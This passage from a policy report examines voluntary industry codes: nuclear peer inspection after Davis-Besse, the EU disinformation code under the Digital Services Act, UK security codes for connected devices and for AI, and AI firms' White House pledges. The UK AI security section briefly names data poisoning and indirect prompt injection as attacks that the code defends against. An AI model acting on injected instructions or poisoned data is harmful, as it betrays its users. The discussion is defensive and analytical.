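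Utilities also had a financial reason to run plants better. From the late 1980s some states let owners earn more when their reactors produced more. Around 2000, electricity deregulation moved about half of the country's reactors from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power on the open market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the sold reactors. They had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions. She suggests that owners took better care of their plants because selling at market prices made every day of shutdown expensive.

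That finding is uncertain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in this research's data and methods and found much smaller and less significant effects. Hausman published a reply the same year. She had already cautioned in a summary of her study that her estimates were noisy and that the benefit depended on a regulator able to shut down unsafe plants.

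Deregulation came too late to explain most of the industry's progress. Output is the easiest measure to trace over the whole period. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, American reactors produced 57.6% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 67.5% in 1990, 86.8% in 1999 and almost 91% in 2010. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, an NBER paper by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, associates deregulation and ownership mergers with a rise of 10 percentage points. If only half the fleet gained that much, the effect across the whole fleet was about 5 points out of a total rise of 33.

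INPO probably contributed to the nuclear industry's improvement, but nobody has measured how much. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own Jeff Place gives utility staff most of the credit for the improvement and describes INPO as one of several bodies that helped.

### Davis-Besse and the cost of secrecy

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the reactor's cooling water had leaked and eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold the water in. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, considered the damage the most serious safety problem at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island (GAO 2004).

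NRC inspectors concluded that signs of the corrosion had been present since at least 1998 and that the owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to notice them, Nuclear Engineering International reported. An INPO team would normally have visited at least once in that time. A task force blamed FirstEnergy and the NRC. It also blamed the nuclear industry for failing to follow up relevant experience from other plants, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of its findings. Spreading such lessons is one of INPO's main jobs.

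The failure exposed a weakness in peer inspection. Experts from other plants are well placed to spot a plant that falls below normal practice, but they are less likely to question something the whole industry takes for granted. Counting scrams would not have helped either, because a slowly corroding lid does not shut down a reactor until it fails. Careful operation is usually profitable, but in this case the incentives discouraged it, because the plant had to stop producing electricity for the lid to be cleaned and inspected properly.

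INPO responded to Davis-Besse by raising its standards. In a confidential report it warned that the root cause, putting production before safety, might be a wider problem in the industry. It told every plant to discuss the case with its managers and assess its own attitude to safety. In 2003 it began special inspections for boric acid corrosion, and in 2005 it added principles of safety culture to its performance objectives.

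The public learned of that report only because somebody leaked it to the New York Times (Schaefer, 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*). Pate's letter about Peach Bottom was also marked private. People who live near a plant cannot look up its grade, and outsiders cannot readily check whether INPO's inspectors missed a danger or saw it and failed to press the owner. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

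These criticisms are reasonable, but publishing the reports might not resolve them. INPO's early reports became vague because too many people would read them. A better safeguard is to let the public regulator see the inspectors' findings, and INPO encourages plants to show the NRC their results.

### What made the code demanding

INPO depended on conditions that few industries share. When the oil spill commission studied it, only 26 utilities ran all 104 American reactors, so their chief executives could meet in one room and knew one another's records. Responsible Care's association had several times as many members, and most American chemical producers did not belong to it. Each utility's future also depended on the worst performer in a way that a bank's or a chemical company's did not, because the country could replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity.

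The experts on INPO's teams could judge one another's plants because the plants were broadly alike and stayed in one place. Utilities risked little by lending their staff, since most had regional monopolies when INPO began and did not compete for customers. Peer inspection is less suited to offshore drilling. The head of ExxonMobil told the commission that his industry kept moving to new locations and new technologies, and a regulator warned that companies might not let competitors' staff see confidential methods.

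Finally, a utility that ignored INPO risked more than embarrassment. Its insurance premiums could rise, it could lose its insurance, and the regulator could close the plant. Because oil companies drill on public property, the commission thought the government could put similar pressure on them by making membership of a safety institute a condition of their leases. But it insisted that the American Petroleum Institute should not run such a body, because that trade association lobbied for the industry and had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power because it believes doing so would damage its credibility as an inspector.

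## The EU's code against disinformation, from 2018 to the Digital Services Act

The chemical companies and the nuclear utilities wrote their codes to protect themselves after a disaster, but the EU's code against disinformation began with a request from the European Commission. In April 2018 the Commission called on online platforms and advertisers to agree on a code, and they did so by September. At first nobody outside the companies could readily check whether they kept to it. Since July 2025 the code has been part of the framework of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, and independent auditors must examine the largest platforms' compliance every year. Its signatories include Google, Microsoft and Meta. Google and Microsoft also signed the AI code, but Meta refused to.

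The European Commission defines disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that people create or spread for profit or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. Much of it is lawful, which makes it hard to ban.

### A code written by the companies it covered

The Commission set up a forum in which a working group of platforms and advertising associations wrote the code. A Sounding Board of media representatives, academics, fact-checkers and campaigners could only comment on it. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), the code had 15 commitments under five headings: keeping advertising money away from disinformation, openness about political advertising, action against fake accounts and bots, tools for users, and help for researchers.

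Signatories chose which commitments to accept. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed in October 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. Twitter was the only platform that declined any commitments, leaving out one to help users judge news that might be false and another to rank authoritative information more prominently.

The Sounding Board unanimously rejected the text. *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018) found that it had no clear commitments, measurable objectives or means of enforcement. The board concluded that the text was "by no means self-regulation" and that the platforms had not delivered a code of practice. Two days later the Commission published the code and the opinion together.

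The companies' first reports supported the complaint about measurement. Facebook, for example, reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019. Readers could not tell from this figure how many fake accounts remained or, because it was global, what had changed in the EU.

### The first year

The Commission's 2020 assessment drew on the companies' own reports, a consultancy's study and monitoring by ERGA, the group of national media regulators. It found the clearest change in political advertising. Before the European Parliament elections of May 2019, the main platforms labelled political advertisements and put them in searchable public libraries, which none of them had done in the EU before. Facebook ran about 444,000 such advertisements there between March and September 2019, for which advertisers paid €31.5 million. *Cracking the Code* (Colliver, 2020), an evaluation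 for the think tank ISD, also found the most notable progress in this area. But the system had gaps, such as Facebook's sponsor label disappearing when a user shared the advertisement.

Much of the rest looks like a record of what the platforms were already doing. On advertising money, they reported policies against deceptive business practices and unsupported commercial claims, which any seller of advertising might have. They acted mainly against "imposter" websites, which pretend to be someone else. The European Commission could not tell whether they had done anything about sites that openly and persistently publish falsehoods. ERGA noted that many of the tools the companies listed were American products that they had not yet translated or adapted for Europe.

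Before the elections, the Commission closely monitored the code's first three headings: advertising money, political advertising and fake accounts. Measures under the other two, for users and researchers, lagged behind. The monitoring probably helped progress under the first three, although the approaching elections also gave the platforms their own reasons to act.

No independent organisation checked the companies' reports. The signatories had promised to appoint one but never did, which the Commission called a breach of the code. The only penalty for a breach was expulsion, which depended, as it had in the chemical industry, on the signatories' willingness to expel one of their own. The code also did not apply to companies that had not signed it. TikTok had not yet signed when videos blaming Covid-19 on 5G masts spread on its platform early in the pandemic.

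ERGA recommended a legal backstop, with a regulator to monitor and enforce the commitments. The media regulators in ERGA had an obvious interest in that recommendation, but the consultancy Valdani, Vicari and Associates reached a similar conclusion.

### Indicators, reports and a task force

In May 2021 the Commission published guidance on how to repair the code, and a new version with 34 signatories followed in June 2022. The signatories included fact-checkers and campaign groups, kinds of organisation that could only comment in 2018 but now took part in the revision. According to Euronews (2024), the new version had 44 commitments and 128 more specific measures. The text on the signatories' website, Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *The Code*, now has 43 commitments.

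Most measures come with questions that a signatory must answer in its reports. Under Commitment 2, for instance, platforms promise to stop people using their advertising systems to spread disinformation, and one measure is to adapt how they review advertisements. A platform that accepts this measure must describe its review procedures and report how many advertisements it removed in each EU country and how many people those advertisements had reached. The country figures address ERGA's complaint that companies gave only EU-wide totals.

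Very large platforms report every six months and other signatories every year, and the reports are on a public website. The signatories also agreed to develop indicators of how much disinformation circulates overall, because a count of removals cannot show whether the problem is shrinking. In 2023 the company TrustLab published a comparison of platforms. According to The Verge Today, X (formerly Twitter) had the highest engagement with false content relative to other content, though TikTok, YouTube and Facebook had more in absolute terms.

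A permanent task force, which the Commission chairs, keeps the code up to date. Its members are the code's signatories and representatives of several public bodies, including ERGA. The task force decides by consensus, so a single platform can block a tougher text.

Signatories also kept the freedom to accept only the measures they consider "relevant and pertinent" to their services, though they must explain any they leave out. They can later drop a measure they no longer consider relevant or practicable. They have to discuss this with the task force first but do not need its agreement. In 2022 the average platform service subscribed to just under 60% of the measures. No service could have subscribed to all of them, because some apply only to advertisers or fact-checkers.

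### What the Digital Services Act changed

The DSA requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and to reduce them. The phrase has a different meaning in the AI Act; in the DSA it covers harms such as those to elections and public debate. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which leaves them and the Commission with the same uncertainty about what is required as the AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate risks. The DSA allows voluntary codes of conduct to fill in the detail.

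On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the disinformation code for this purpose. It took effect as a code of conduct on 1 July 2025, the date the signatories had requested. The code's legal weight changed, although its wording stayed almost the same.

Adherence to the code can now count in a platform's favour. The European Commission's *Commission endorses integration of voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* says full adherence "may be considered" an appropriate way to reduce risk, and calls the code a benchmark for compliance with the DSA. Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group that has signed the code, points out in *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* that the DSA's preamble treats an unexplained refusal to take part as a possible sign of a breach.

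A senior EU official told Euronews (2025) that signing the code does not "presume innocence". Unlike section 17 of the British health and safety act, the DSA does not shift the burden of proof to a company that departs from a code, so the Commission still has to build its own case against a platform that ignores the disinformation code.

The annual audit is the most concrete change. An independent firm examines whether a very large platform has kept the commitments it accepted. If the findings are negative, the platform has a month to act on the auditor's recommendations and must tell the Commission what it did. Nobody could demand this under the earlier versions. But the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and under the code these are expected to differ between companies. Experts quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*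 also worried that, without guidance from the Commission, nobody could judge the quality of the audits.

### How the platforms lowered their commitments

Twitter was the first large platform to leave the code. In early 2023, according to EU Reporter, the Commission complained that Twitter's first report under the new version was "short of data". The company withdrew that May and faced no penalty under the code for doing so.

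The others stayed but committed to fewer measures. On 22 January 2025, three weeks before the endorsement, the Commission published the platforms' updated lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) compares these lists with those from 2022 for services owned by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. The table counts a measure once for each service that accepted it.

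| Subject of the measures | 2022 | January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Other advertising | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Running the code (reports, website, task force) | 365 | 313 | −14% |
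| All measures | 855 | 586 | −31% |

Platforms' subscriptions to the code's measures fell by 31% overall, but by 44% excluding measures for running the code, which do nothing directly about disinformation. By 2025, these administrative measures made up more than half of those the platforms still subscribed to.

Microsoft made the largest cuts, with Bing, LinkedIn and its advertising business each giving up more than half of their measures. Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn and Bing dropped fact-checking entirely. Facebook and Instagram gave up about 15% of their measures and kept nearly all of those on fact-checking, but Meta reserved the right to reconsider. TikTok kept some fact-checking commitments on condition that similar services did the same. A common requirement is supposed to protect careful companies from being undercut, but under this condition another service's withdrawal could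 release TikTok from its commitments.

Some of the companies' reasons were weak. LinkedIn said that the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks, but its own risk assessment for 2024 had rated election misinformation as a high risk and listed outside fact-checkers among its defences. Google called the measures neither relevant nor practicable and said it offered users other tools, but did not name those tools in its list.

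Other withdrawals are easier to defend. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the political advertising measures because they did not accept political advertisements. Democracy Reporting International replies that a ban also needs checking, and found that Romanian politicians had got round TikTok's ban. Every platform withdrew from a commitment to fund an independent body to vet researchers who want data, but by then the DSA itself gave researchers a right to request data, which covered part of what the code was meant to do.

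LinkedIn dropped several measures on tools for users, citing "auditing challenges" and saying that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. It had accepted the same terms in 2022, but now an auditor would soon check whether it had complied. The platforms also faced other pressures at the time. On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and attacked EU rules as censorship.

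The Commission had little power to object. An EU official said of Meta's commitments, "we cannot force them to stay", Digital Journal reported. The Commission and the national regulators endorsed the code with the shorter lists. The code looked as demanding as before because its text still had 128 measures, but the largest companies had cut their commitments by nearly a third. The AI code allows a cruder version of this choice, since a company can sign one chapter and leave the others.

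### What the reports show

Reports under the 2022 version of the code gave outsiders far more to examine than those of 2019. Nine academics reviewed the first set, from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter. According to The Journal, they judged that 55% of the answers to descriptive questions and 64% of the answers that called for figures were missing or incomplete. They rated only the section on political advertising adequate.

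Later reports had similar faults. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, studied the reports for January to June 2024 in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). Euronews reported that EDMO found a "clear gap" between what the platforms had promised and what anyone could verify, with weaknesses in "transparency, independent oversight and measurable outcomes" under every commitment it examined.

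By the first half of 2026 the code was part of the DSA framework, but the companies still did not all record their measures in the same way. Medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026) reports that Meta removed 5,455,002 advertisements from Facebook and Instagram in those six months and attributed 67,225 of them, about 1%, to breaches of its rules on misinformation or inauthentic behaviour. The article notes that such a number cannot show how much the company missed, how long it stayed up or how many people saw it. Facebook's 2019 count of fake accounts had the same limitation.

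The reports have been of some use. Democracy Reporting International says they were the only source of figures on how many researchers had asked each platform for data and how many it had turned down. The code also has a rapid response system, through which fact-checkers and campaigners can alert platforms to urgent material during elections. The European Commission calls the system very effective, and Democracy Reporting International says that working with the platforms has led the companies to make timely decisions. Both are participants, however, and neither gives a measurement to support its claim.

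Outside evidence is also limited. In *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*, Quaritsch (2026) examined elections in Romania, Germany and Poland in 2024 and 2025. In Romania, the intelligence services had uncovered an influence campaign involving more than 25,000 TikTok accounts. She concluded that outsiders still knew too little about what happened on the platforms to judge whether the platforms' precautions were sufficient.

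### The free-speech objection

Critics both for and against regulation have worried that the code leads platforms to suppress lawful speech. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected in *EU*, its response to the 2018 version, that the code failed to protect fundamental rights. The Commission partly agreed in its 2020 assessment, noting that the code did not require platforms to let users appeal when they wrongly demoted a post or suspended an account.

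The Commission answers the charge of censorship by saying that the code upholds free speech and is voluntary. The code includes fact-checking, for example, but does not force platforms to use it. This answer is legally sound, but it fits poorly with the Commission's hope that platforms will treat the code as a benchmark. The DSA has done more than the code for users who want to appeal platforms' decisions. In November 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*, the Commission accepted Meta's promise to let people explain their appeals in more detail and attach evidence.

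### Audits and fines

The disinformation code became part of the audits in their third cycle, which covers 2025 and 2026, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. A related code on hate speech had entered the audits a year earlier, but only five of the seven very large platforms that had subscribed to it included its commitments in their 2025 audit reports.

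Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that many auditors in the 2026 audits declined to judge a platform on any subject that regulators were already investigating, arguing that the regulators had information auditors could not see. KPMG gave no verdict on how TikTok protected minors or on its tools for reporting illegal content. If auditors treat disinformation in the same way, they will say little about the platforms that most concern the Commission. The Commission has had a case open against Meta since 2024 that covers disinformation and deceptive advertising.

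The DSA's fines are for breaching the law itself, so companies can be fined whether or not they have signed the code. The Commission fined X in December 2025, two and a half years after it left the code. According to Windwehr (2026), in *Geschichten aus dem DSC-Beirat*, this was partly because X gave researchers too little access to data, a subject the code also covers. Leaving had freed X from reporting under the code but not from the legal duty to provide access. Meta kept more of its commitments than Google, Microsoft or TikTok, but that did not protect it either.

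Legal backing may have helped hold Meta to its promises in Europe. Meta ended fact-checking in the United States but kept nearly all its fact-checking commitments in the EU, and by mid-2026 it had not introduced the user-written notes that replaced its US fact-checkers there. The open investigation would have given Meta a reason for caution even without the code, so comparing the EU with the United States does not separate the code's effect from the investigation's.

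Backing from the DSA could not make any company promise more. The Commission gained most from its power to investigate, which can fill gaps in the companies' reports. On 3 December 2026 it announced preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission estimated that millions of these advertisements had appeared in the EU and that users had seen them billions of times (Hancock 2026, *EU*, Dow Jones). In its latest report under the code, Meta had counted only the advertisements it took down.

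## The UK's security codes for connected devices and for AI

Even after the EU gave its disinformation code legal backing, each platform still chose which measures to accept. By contrast, the UK government turned only a small part of its code for internet-connected household products into law, but that part binds every company that sells such products in the UK.

These products, which the industry calls the consumer Internet of Things (IoT), include cameras, baby monitors and smart speakers. Their poor security can harm people who never bought one. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and other devices, mostly by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. Its operators then used the devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites went offline.

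### Thirteen guidelines that experts already agreed on

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* in 2018 because many devices on sale lacked basic protections. Its 13 guidelines include encrypting communications, checking the data that devices receive, and making it easy for owners to delete personal information. The government gave priority to the three it expected to bring the most benefit soonest: no default passwords, a policy for receiving reports of security flaws, and regular software updates.

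The code's guidelines were not new. DCMS, the department then responsible for digital policy, wrote the code with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, and said it brought together "what is widely considered good practice". The department also published a *Mapping of IoT Security Recommendations, Guidance and Standards* (2018), which links the guidelines to existing advice from other organisations. *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services*, a blog post defending the code, concedes that it contains "nothing truly ground-breaking". The post says manufacturers had shipped insecure products because they paid no attention to security design, and presents the guidelines as a minimum standard for every product.

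The code for connected devices recorded what experts already recommended, but it asked most manufacturers to change. The best evidence comes from a yearly survey by Copper Horse, a security consultancy, for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. Copper Horse checks whether popular manufacturers give outsiders a way to report a security flaw. In 2018, only 9.7% did.

Makers of connected devices for businesses were far ahead of consumer brands. The latest edition of *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 of 48 makers of business devices had a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, although the British code was not written for them. Business customers probably ask about security before they buy. The code's guideline on reporting would have matched what these companies normally did, but it asked more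 of consumer brands.

### Why the government stopped waiting

The table shows the share of consumer manufacturers in the survey that had a way to report flaws.

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

The drop in 2023 came from adding many more companies to the sample. David Rogers, who co-wrote the survey, also worked on the code, but Copper Horse publishes the data, so anyone can check the results.

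The code had little visible effect in its first full year. IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) reported that 86.7% of 330 manufacturers still offered no way to report flaws. At that year's pace, the rest would have needed more than twenty years to offer one. The government had begun consulting on compulsory rules in May 2019, seven months after publishing the code.

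Manufacturers had little reason to adopt the code quickly. Shoppers can compare cameras on price and picture quality, but they can't see whether the maker would fix a security flaw. When someone hijacks a camera to attack a website, the victim is usually a stranger to the maker and the owner. Nobody checked whether companies followed the code, and those that ignored it faced no penalty.

A voluntary code seems to have worked better for app stores. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* that all the major app store operators are implementing its security code for app stores. A few large companies run those stores, so officials can press each one, whereas the device survey covers 491 manufacturers, some of which don't have a website.

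### From code to standard to law

The government took the IoT code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three bodies that the EU recognises to write European standards. ETSI published a specification based on the code in 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. The standard divides the code's broad guidelines into more precise provisions that a laboratory can test. Manufacturers outside Britain also had more reason to follow a European standard than to follow guidance from a British ministry.

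The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 (PSTI Act) then let ministers set legal requirements. The first rules, which took effect in April 2024, cover only the three priority guidelines, and two of those in a weaker form.

| Subject | The 2018 code | The law since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | No default passwords | Each device has its own password, or the user sets one |
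| Reports of flaws | Publish a contact and deal with reports promptly | Publish a contact and say when people who report flaws will hear back |
| Updates | Supply timely updates and say how long they will continue | Say how long security updates will continue |
| The other ten guidelines | Recommended | No requirement |

A company that promises security updates for only a few months complies with the UK's rules for connected devices as long as it says so. It must tell people who report a flaw when to expect an answer, but the rules set no deadline for fixing it. The government probably chose these duties partly because an official can check them by looking at a product or a website, whereas checking whether a device stores passwords securely takes a laboratory.

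In exchange, the government gained the power to fine companies up to £10 million or 4% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act also makes retailers responsible for what they stock, much as Responsible Care's members had to audit their distributors. In 2025 Panesar and colleagues sampled popular brands at British retailers and found that 86% had reporting policies, up from 73% a year earlier. All the brands sampled at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had one, compared with 60% at Amazon UK.

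The law does not explain all of that rise. At American retailers the share went from 45% to 78%, and at European ones from 61% to 77%, although no equivalent duty was yet in force there. Some of this increase came from a change of method, because in 2025 the researchers looked at no more than 15 brands per retailer, which cut Walmart's list from 29 and probably removed obscure brands. Some may also be a side effect of the British law, since many manufacturers use one website worldwide.

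The full survey also shows no clear acceleration. The share of manufacturers with a way to report flaws grew by about 4.4 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022, and by about 4.5 between 2022 and 2025. But the researchers also count companies that have a policy and say when they will respond, a test modelled on the PSTI rules. The share of companies that pass more than doubled in 2024, the first survey after the rules took effect, and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the Act by name or appear on a website's legal compliance pages. So the law's most visible effect has been to make more companies publish the information it requires.

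A published policy doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the reports. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link led to an error page. Panesar and colleagues also describe a 2018 case in which a researcher found that a York council app exposed users' personal data and reported it through the council's advertised scheme. The council reported the researcher to the police, who concluded that there had been no offence.

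Small and new brands remain the hardest to reach. Of the 68 manufacturers that joined the survey in 2025, only 16 had a policy for accepting reports of security flaws. Walmart's website offered a vehicle tracker with no brand name, so a researcher who found a flaw would have nobody to contact. The survey projects full adoption around 2040 on current trends, though it suggests the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will bring that date forward. That Act, Australia's 2025 rules for smart devices and an American labelling programme all include a requirement to accept reports of flaws.

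### A code for AI on the same path

In *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* (2026), published by the London security think tank RUSI, an expert described a pattern in British cyber policy: consultation, research, a code, some sort of pledge, then regulation. In the expert's words, the voluntary stage gives industry "enough rope to hang itself with", because weak uptake gives the government its case for a law. The government is now taking a similar route with connected devices for businesses. According to techUK's *Government responds to the call for views on enterprise connected device security*, it will write a code, explore a certification scheme and assess possible regulation.

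For AI, the government planned the first two stages together. In May 2024 it proposed a voluntary code that ETSI would then use as the basis for a global standard. It published the final text, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), in January 2025. The code covers attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data (data poisoning) or hiding instructions in a document that an AI system will later read (indirect prompt injection). It does not cover harm that the systems themselves cause.

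The code applies to almost any organisation that builds or runs an AI system, except academics who never deploy their systems. It is therefore much broader than the EU code's security measures, which apply only to the most advanced models.

The AI code's 13 principles follow a system from design to disposal. Organisations should, for example, train staff about AI threats, keep an inventory of their models and data, and test systems before release. They should also limit how fast outsiders can query a model, to make it harder for attackers to copy, and securely delete models and data they no longer need. Developers and operators also need a published policy for receiving reports of flaws, a provision taken from the IoT code's priorities.

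Each provision uses the wording of technical standards, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Neither is legally binding, but an organisation that wants to say it follows the code has to meet every "shall" provision. This wording also made the code easy to turn into a standard.

### What the consultation changed

The government received 123 responses, and DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) explains how it used them. Comparing the May 2024 draft with the final code shows which demands the government weakened or strengthened.

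| Subject | Draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training material | Shall review at least every six months | Shall review regularly |
| Red teaming (simulated attacks by testers) | Should be part of evaluations | Not mentioned; should use independent security testers |
| Training data from public sources | Shall check that it will not compromise security | Shall document its origin and use |
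| Recovery after an attack | Shall be able to restore a safe version | Should be able to restore a safe version |
| Cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal tampering) | Should document them | Shall release them with model components |
| Guidance for users on limitations and failures | Should provide | Shall provide |
| Controls on risks already identified | Should seek to apply | Shall apply, taking cost into account |

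The text weakened most on two subjects where AI differs from ordinary software, testing and public training data. Some respondents thought the testing provisions were too detailed and pointed out that there was no international framework for red teaming. For public training data, a duty to check became a duty to keep records. The requirements that grew stronger, such as releasing hashes and warning users about limitations, mostly resemble what careful software companies already do.

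DSIT repeatedly said that it did not want the code to be prescriptive, and it moved detail into a separate implementation guide. Only 45% of respondents thought the draft had enough detail and 32% thought it did not, although DSIT described the 45% as a majority.

One new provision requires developers and operators to design AI systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". The code does not say how strong an attack a system has to withstand, so a company could claim to comply after ordinary testing, while a strict reader could ask for a level of protection that no developer can guarantee.

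### How the code compares with existing practice

The code draws heavily on advice that AI companies and governments had already published. DSIT based it on guidelines that the NCSC issued with its American counterpart in 2023, and listed earlier publications beside most of the principles, including documents from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. Much of the code therefore repeats what large developers or their competitors already recommended, though these developers may not all follow that advice.

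Businesses that install AI systems were further behind. A survey commissioned by DSIT of 350 businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it found that 47% had no security practices specific to AI and another 13% were unsure. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build in particular security features, 39% said no and 33% did not know. As with household devices, the code was modest by experts' standards but went well beyond what many of the organisations it covered were doing.

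The consultation responses fit this reading, although they are weak evidence. Between 83% and 90% of respondents supported each of the draft's 12 principles, and 80% supported the plan for a code followed by a standard. But supporting a voluntary document commits a respondent to little, and some of the opponents wanted compulsory rules at once. The answers to a question about cost are stronger evidence. Of the 65 organisations that answered it, 62% expected financial or other effects from meeting the requirements and 15% expected none. Very few gave figures, but companies that already did everything in the code would have had little reason to expect a cost.

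### The ETSI standards and the code's status in 2026

ETSI took about twenty months to get from the IoT code to a European standard, but only ten for AI. In April 2025, ETSI (2025) announced a technical specification with the same 13 principles, divided into 72 items that an organisation can track. After consulting national standards bodies in more than 30 European countries, it adopted the European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), that December.

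The ETSI standard repeats the British provisions almost word for word, and its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". ETSI says the standard contains "existing good practice" alongside "novel measures" but does not mark which are which. Companion documents give worked examples, such as a hospital chatbot, and explain how to assess whether a system conforms.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it, but companies can still ignore it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says the standard can support the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, particularly for high-risk systems. But a company that follows the standard gains no presumption of conformity with the Act unless the standard is harmonised. The article also says that two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards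 that will underpin the Act.

The UK's AI security code is still voluntary and is now slightly out of date compared with the European standard based on it. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) said in January that the government would soon update the code to match the standard. In July, DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) still said the update would come "shortly".

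That study is also the main evidence on uptake. Of 50 companies that sell AI security services, 92% knew of the code and half referred to it when creating or selling their services. But these companies profit when others worry about security, so their interest is weak evidence of whether AI developers have changed anything. Copper Horse's method would not show this either, because an outsider can look for a policy on reporting flaws but cannot see a developer's inventory, staff training or recovery plan.

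In 2025 DSIT declined to make the requirements compulsory, citing support for its two-part plan, though its original proposal had left open the option of regulation. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage AI's risks (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government then planned stronger defences of its own, a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and better protection of essential services through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An amendment later that month would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

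If ministers turn the AI code into law, as they did for household devices, they will probably start with provisions that an inspector can check from outside, such as the duty to publish a policy for reporting flaws. The duty to withstand attacks matters more to users, but Parliament or a regulator would first have to decide how much resistance is enough.

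## AI companies' own safety frameworks and the pledges behind them

Britain's AI security code does not cover the harm that AI systems themselves might cause. The leading AI companies had made promises about such harm before any government drafted a code on it, some to governments and some in their own policies. These promises, and how far the companies keep them, are the baseline for any code on severe AI risks.

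### The White House pledges

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple the following July. They promised, for example, to search their models for dangerous behaviour, to reward outsiders who find flaws, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

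The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that they had. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests that used the pledge's own wording. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

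On average the companies passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The worst results were on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.)

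A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with a zero may still have acted. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to say little about their security. Some full marks are also poor evidence of what a company did. Fourteen companies scored 100% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them passed only because they made no models that produce either.

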